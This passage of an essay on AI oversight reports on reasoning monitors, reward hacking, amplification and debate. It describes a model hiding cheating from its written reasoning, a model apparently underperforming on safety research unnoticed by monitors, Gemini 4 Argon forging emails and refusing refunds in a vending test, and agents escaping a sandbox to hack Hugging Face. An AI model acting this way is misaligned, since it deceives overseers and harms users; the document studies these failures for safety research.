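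*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
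| Terms related to cheating in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that are typical of cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The model wrote about shortcuts much less, but it probably took more of them. If the second row is a fair measure of the total, there were 126 cases of cheating by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who counted only the cases it mentioned would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the problem was shrinking.

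Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model. Mowshowitz quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

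This model had learned to write from human text, but a misdirected penalty still weakened the link between what it wrote and what it did. So human data makes readable reasoning possible, but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

A model's reasoning can also omit important decisions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matching tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* also quotes Marcus Williams, who sees no evidence of a deliberate strategy and thinks the model may find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

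The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

According to Mowshowitz, Google found that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning if it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. The performance loss is encouraging, because if models have to write out their real reasoning to do difficult work, monitors should be most useful on the tasks where a model could do the most damage. Monitors would lose that advantage if a model could reason equally well without words.

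### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Even honest, readable reasoning may be hard to follow if it depends on ideas no human has had before. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero, which had learned chess by self-play.

The researchers first had to find the ideas. Inside the network, a chess position becomes a long list of numbers, z. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in this space, given by another list of numbers, v. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

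v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. (The simplest v is the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs.) Such a v represents something that is more present in the positions AlphaZero aims for than in the ones it avoids. For some plans the inequality runs the other way, because the point of the plan is to prevent something.

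This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters:

- An idea had to be teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the relevant moves, on examples of the idea, and checked whether it did better on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- An idea had to be new. They kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

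Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, then took part in the human test. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
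| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of the 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to get the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king, so White could later give up its queen for a lasting advantage. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. On puzzles based on that idea, the same player solved none out of four before studying AlphaZero's lines and two out of four afterwards.

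The evidence is encouraging but limited. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the later ones may have been easier. Players didn't seem to learn one idea, valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on this idea but not in a later one. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, perhaps out of habit.

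People can probably learn some superhuman knowledge, at least if they are among the best in the world and somebody has picked out teachable ideas. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. Supervision also requires people to notice when a plan is bad, which is a different skill from learning a good one. Go players had plenty of KataGo's games to study, but they learned that it misjudges large rings of stones only after a program trained to beat it exposed the flaw.

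### Rewards that stand in for goals

AlphaGo Zero was rewarded for winning, which was also what DeepMind wanted it to do. For a language model, however, a reward based on checking its output is usually a stand-in for the real goal. For example, developers want software that works, but they reward the model for passing a set of tests.

This gap can grow more serious as tasks get harder. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 0.1% of a model's attempts pass the tests by some trick. On an easy task, where 10% of attempts pass by solving the task, tricks make up about 1% of the rewarded attempts. On a hard task, where only 0.01% pass by solving it, tricks make up about 91%. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so on the hard task it mostly teaches the trick. As a model improves, its developers have to train it more on hard tasks.

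Anthropic ran into this kind of problem in February 2026. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, a Romanian summary of Axios reporting, says researchers undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behaviour. An internal review later flagged problems in over 10% of the model's active training environments, including badly configured tasks and opportunities to cheat.

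Another case comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its bank balance at the end. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a Russian news report, says that when the AI safety company Andon Labs tested Gemini 4 Argon, the model came third but forged confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for faulty goods. In one case it reasoned that it should ignore a customer's request because a refund would reduce its balance and therefore its score.

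Silver and Sutton list profit among the signals from the world that could serve as rewards. The vending-machine test used such a signal, measured after the fact with no expert prejudging each decision, and it still left out something people care about. Because this was a test rather than training, it doesn't show where the model learned the behaviour. The log recorded the model's motive as well as its refusal, which shows why readable reasoning is useful.

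A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, an early account, says they were after the answers to the test. METR later concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards and told the agents to hack things, but it had not intended them to target a real company.

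Developers can reduce reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models cheated in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest that how much a model cheats depends heavily on how developers train it. But Gray Swan warns that even a small rate adds up, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. A model with a 0.8% rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. Tests also detect only the kinds of cheating that their designers thought to look for.

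Silver and Sutton propose continually adjusting the reward. They argue that if a system were maximising paperclip production, people would show concern, and the reward could change long before the system used up the Earth's resources. An agent that learns from experience might also notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. They compare adjusting the reward to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them, and they accept that it offers no guarantee.

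This should work for mistakes that people notice in time. It would work less well if the system learned to prevent complaints without fixing their cause. In Google's training run, visible signs of cheating became rarer while the cheating itself probably increased.

Going back to human ratings would not remove the problem, because a rating is a stand-in too. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. With checked rewards, at least, a false proof can't earn a reward by being persuasive. People can rate things that no checker measures, such as whether a refusal was fair, but only as far as they can see what happened.

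### Improving a policy without changing its aims

Paul Christiano was more hopeful. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, he argued that the system's training loop could be a model for building AI systems that do what people want.

Christiano's argument starts from the difficulty of writing down a reward that captures what people care about. An ordinary reinforcement learner optimises whatever reward it gets, including the mistakes in it. He described AlphaGo Zero instead as a system that repeatedly improves a policy and then copies the result. The process moves towards a point where more searching would not change the network's choices. If each improvement made the policy wiser without changing its aims, a policy that began with good aims could become very capable and still have them.

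Christiano wrote that tree search wouldn't be suitable for this, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve good aims. He suggested letting the policy think for longer, or splitting a question into parts and having a copy of the policy answer each one. He called this step capability amplification.

For example, a city official might ask whether to build a tram line. She could have one copy of a model estimate the cost, another the number of passengers and a third the effect on traffic, then combine their answers. Developers would train the next model to give her combined answer directly. In the next round, her assistants would be more capable, so she could take on a larger question. People would still supply judgement, but only about questions small enough for them to handle.

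OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, tested the idea on five simple computing tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The system never saw correct answers to the full problems, only how to combine solutions to smaller ones. It did about as well as a system trained on the correct answers. OpenAI noted that AlphaGo Zero started with a training signal, the result of the game, whereas amplification has to build one from small pieces.

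The results show that the method can work when a problem divides neatly into parts. A program played the human's role in all five tasks, so the experiments didn't test human judgement. It is also unclear whether people could divide up a question like how promising a scientific theory is, where the answer may depend on considering everything together.

Commenters on Christiano's essay raised two main objections. One was that the copying step might not be safe. A network can match its teacher on the training questions but behave differently on others, and small failures could accumulate. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a lasting flaw, there would be a 39% chance of at least one after 50 rounds. Researchers could test each copy on difficult cases or inspect its internals, but the commenter who raised this objection doubted that a system built under such restrictions could compete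 with an unrestricted one. He guessed that a safe version had only a 10% chance of being ready within five times as long as an unrestricted one would take, but said he knew of no strong evidence either way on how well restricted systems would compete.

The other objection was that Christiano's system would lack a check against reality like the one that winning or losing provides in Go. One reply was that the process eventually reaches questions a person can answer without the model's help, and that these provide a similar check. That seems right for the small questions. But the large answers still depend on how well people divide the questions and recombine the answers, and there is no final score to reveal mistakes in those steps.

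### Debate as a game with a winner

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a person pick the winner of a debate between two copies of a model. The copies take turns arguing for different answers to a question, and the person decides which one gave the more truthful and useful information. The winner earns a reward and the loser receives an equal penalty, so developers can train the debaters by self-play. As in Go, each debater always faces an equally strong opponent, whose job here is to expose its mistakes.

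Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose an answer depends on a million steps of reasoning, too many for a judge to check. One debater divides the argument into ten parts, and the other picks the part it believes is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen part, and after six rounds the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle far harder questions through debate than by reading a single argument.

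Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, so a perfected strategy would be safe against any opponent, but only in the sense of winning the judge's verdict as often as possible. If judges reliably prefer a confident falsehood to a complicated truth, self-play will train the debaters to tell confident falsehoods.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them to support rival answers.

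In 2024, several groups tested debate with language models. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate the answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without any help to 88%, and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Judges also answered more accurately when the debaters were made more persuasive. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael came closer to the original proposal by training debaters through self-play. This made a model judge more accurate, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge without an opponent did not.

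Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. It also worked clearly better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, including mathematics and programming, that comparison gave mixed results.

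These experiments support debate mainly where the judge lacks information. A debater can settle many disputes about a story by quoting it. People supervising a superhuman model would more often face arguments that are too difficult for them to judge even with all the information, and the evidence that debate helps in those cases is much weaker.

The honest debater also may not know where the mistake is. In the million-step example, the opponent has to pick the right part each time. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side can locate the flaw. The honest debater might be confident that the conclusion is wrong but have no particular step to challenge. Judges could distrust all such arguments, but they would then reject some correct ones.

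### Supervision without correct labels

Debate still needs a judge, but in self-labelled supervision the model judges the answers itself. The main attraction of self-labelling is that it might work on tasks people can't judge. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for labels that fit together. Training on its labels worked about as well as training on correct labels in several tests, and ICM outperformed people at guessing a blogger's gender. If human ratings reward convincing errors, labels drawn from a model's own knowledge could be better.

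The weakness is that people would need correct answers to check whether the method had worked. Canavan and colleagues showed that such methods can label statements by political leaning instead of truth, but they already knew which statements were true. On questions beyond human ability, wrong labels could look as coherent as right ones.

Some of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested separate statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. The researchers also needed the correct answers to label these groups, because they assigned "true" and "false" in whichever way gave the better score.

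Developers could estimate how often the labels are wrong by hiding some questions with known answers among the rest. If the known questions included statements from both political sides, this would catch a method that labeled statements by political leaning instead of truth, but it would miss a method that made errors only on questions people couldn't answer.
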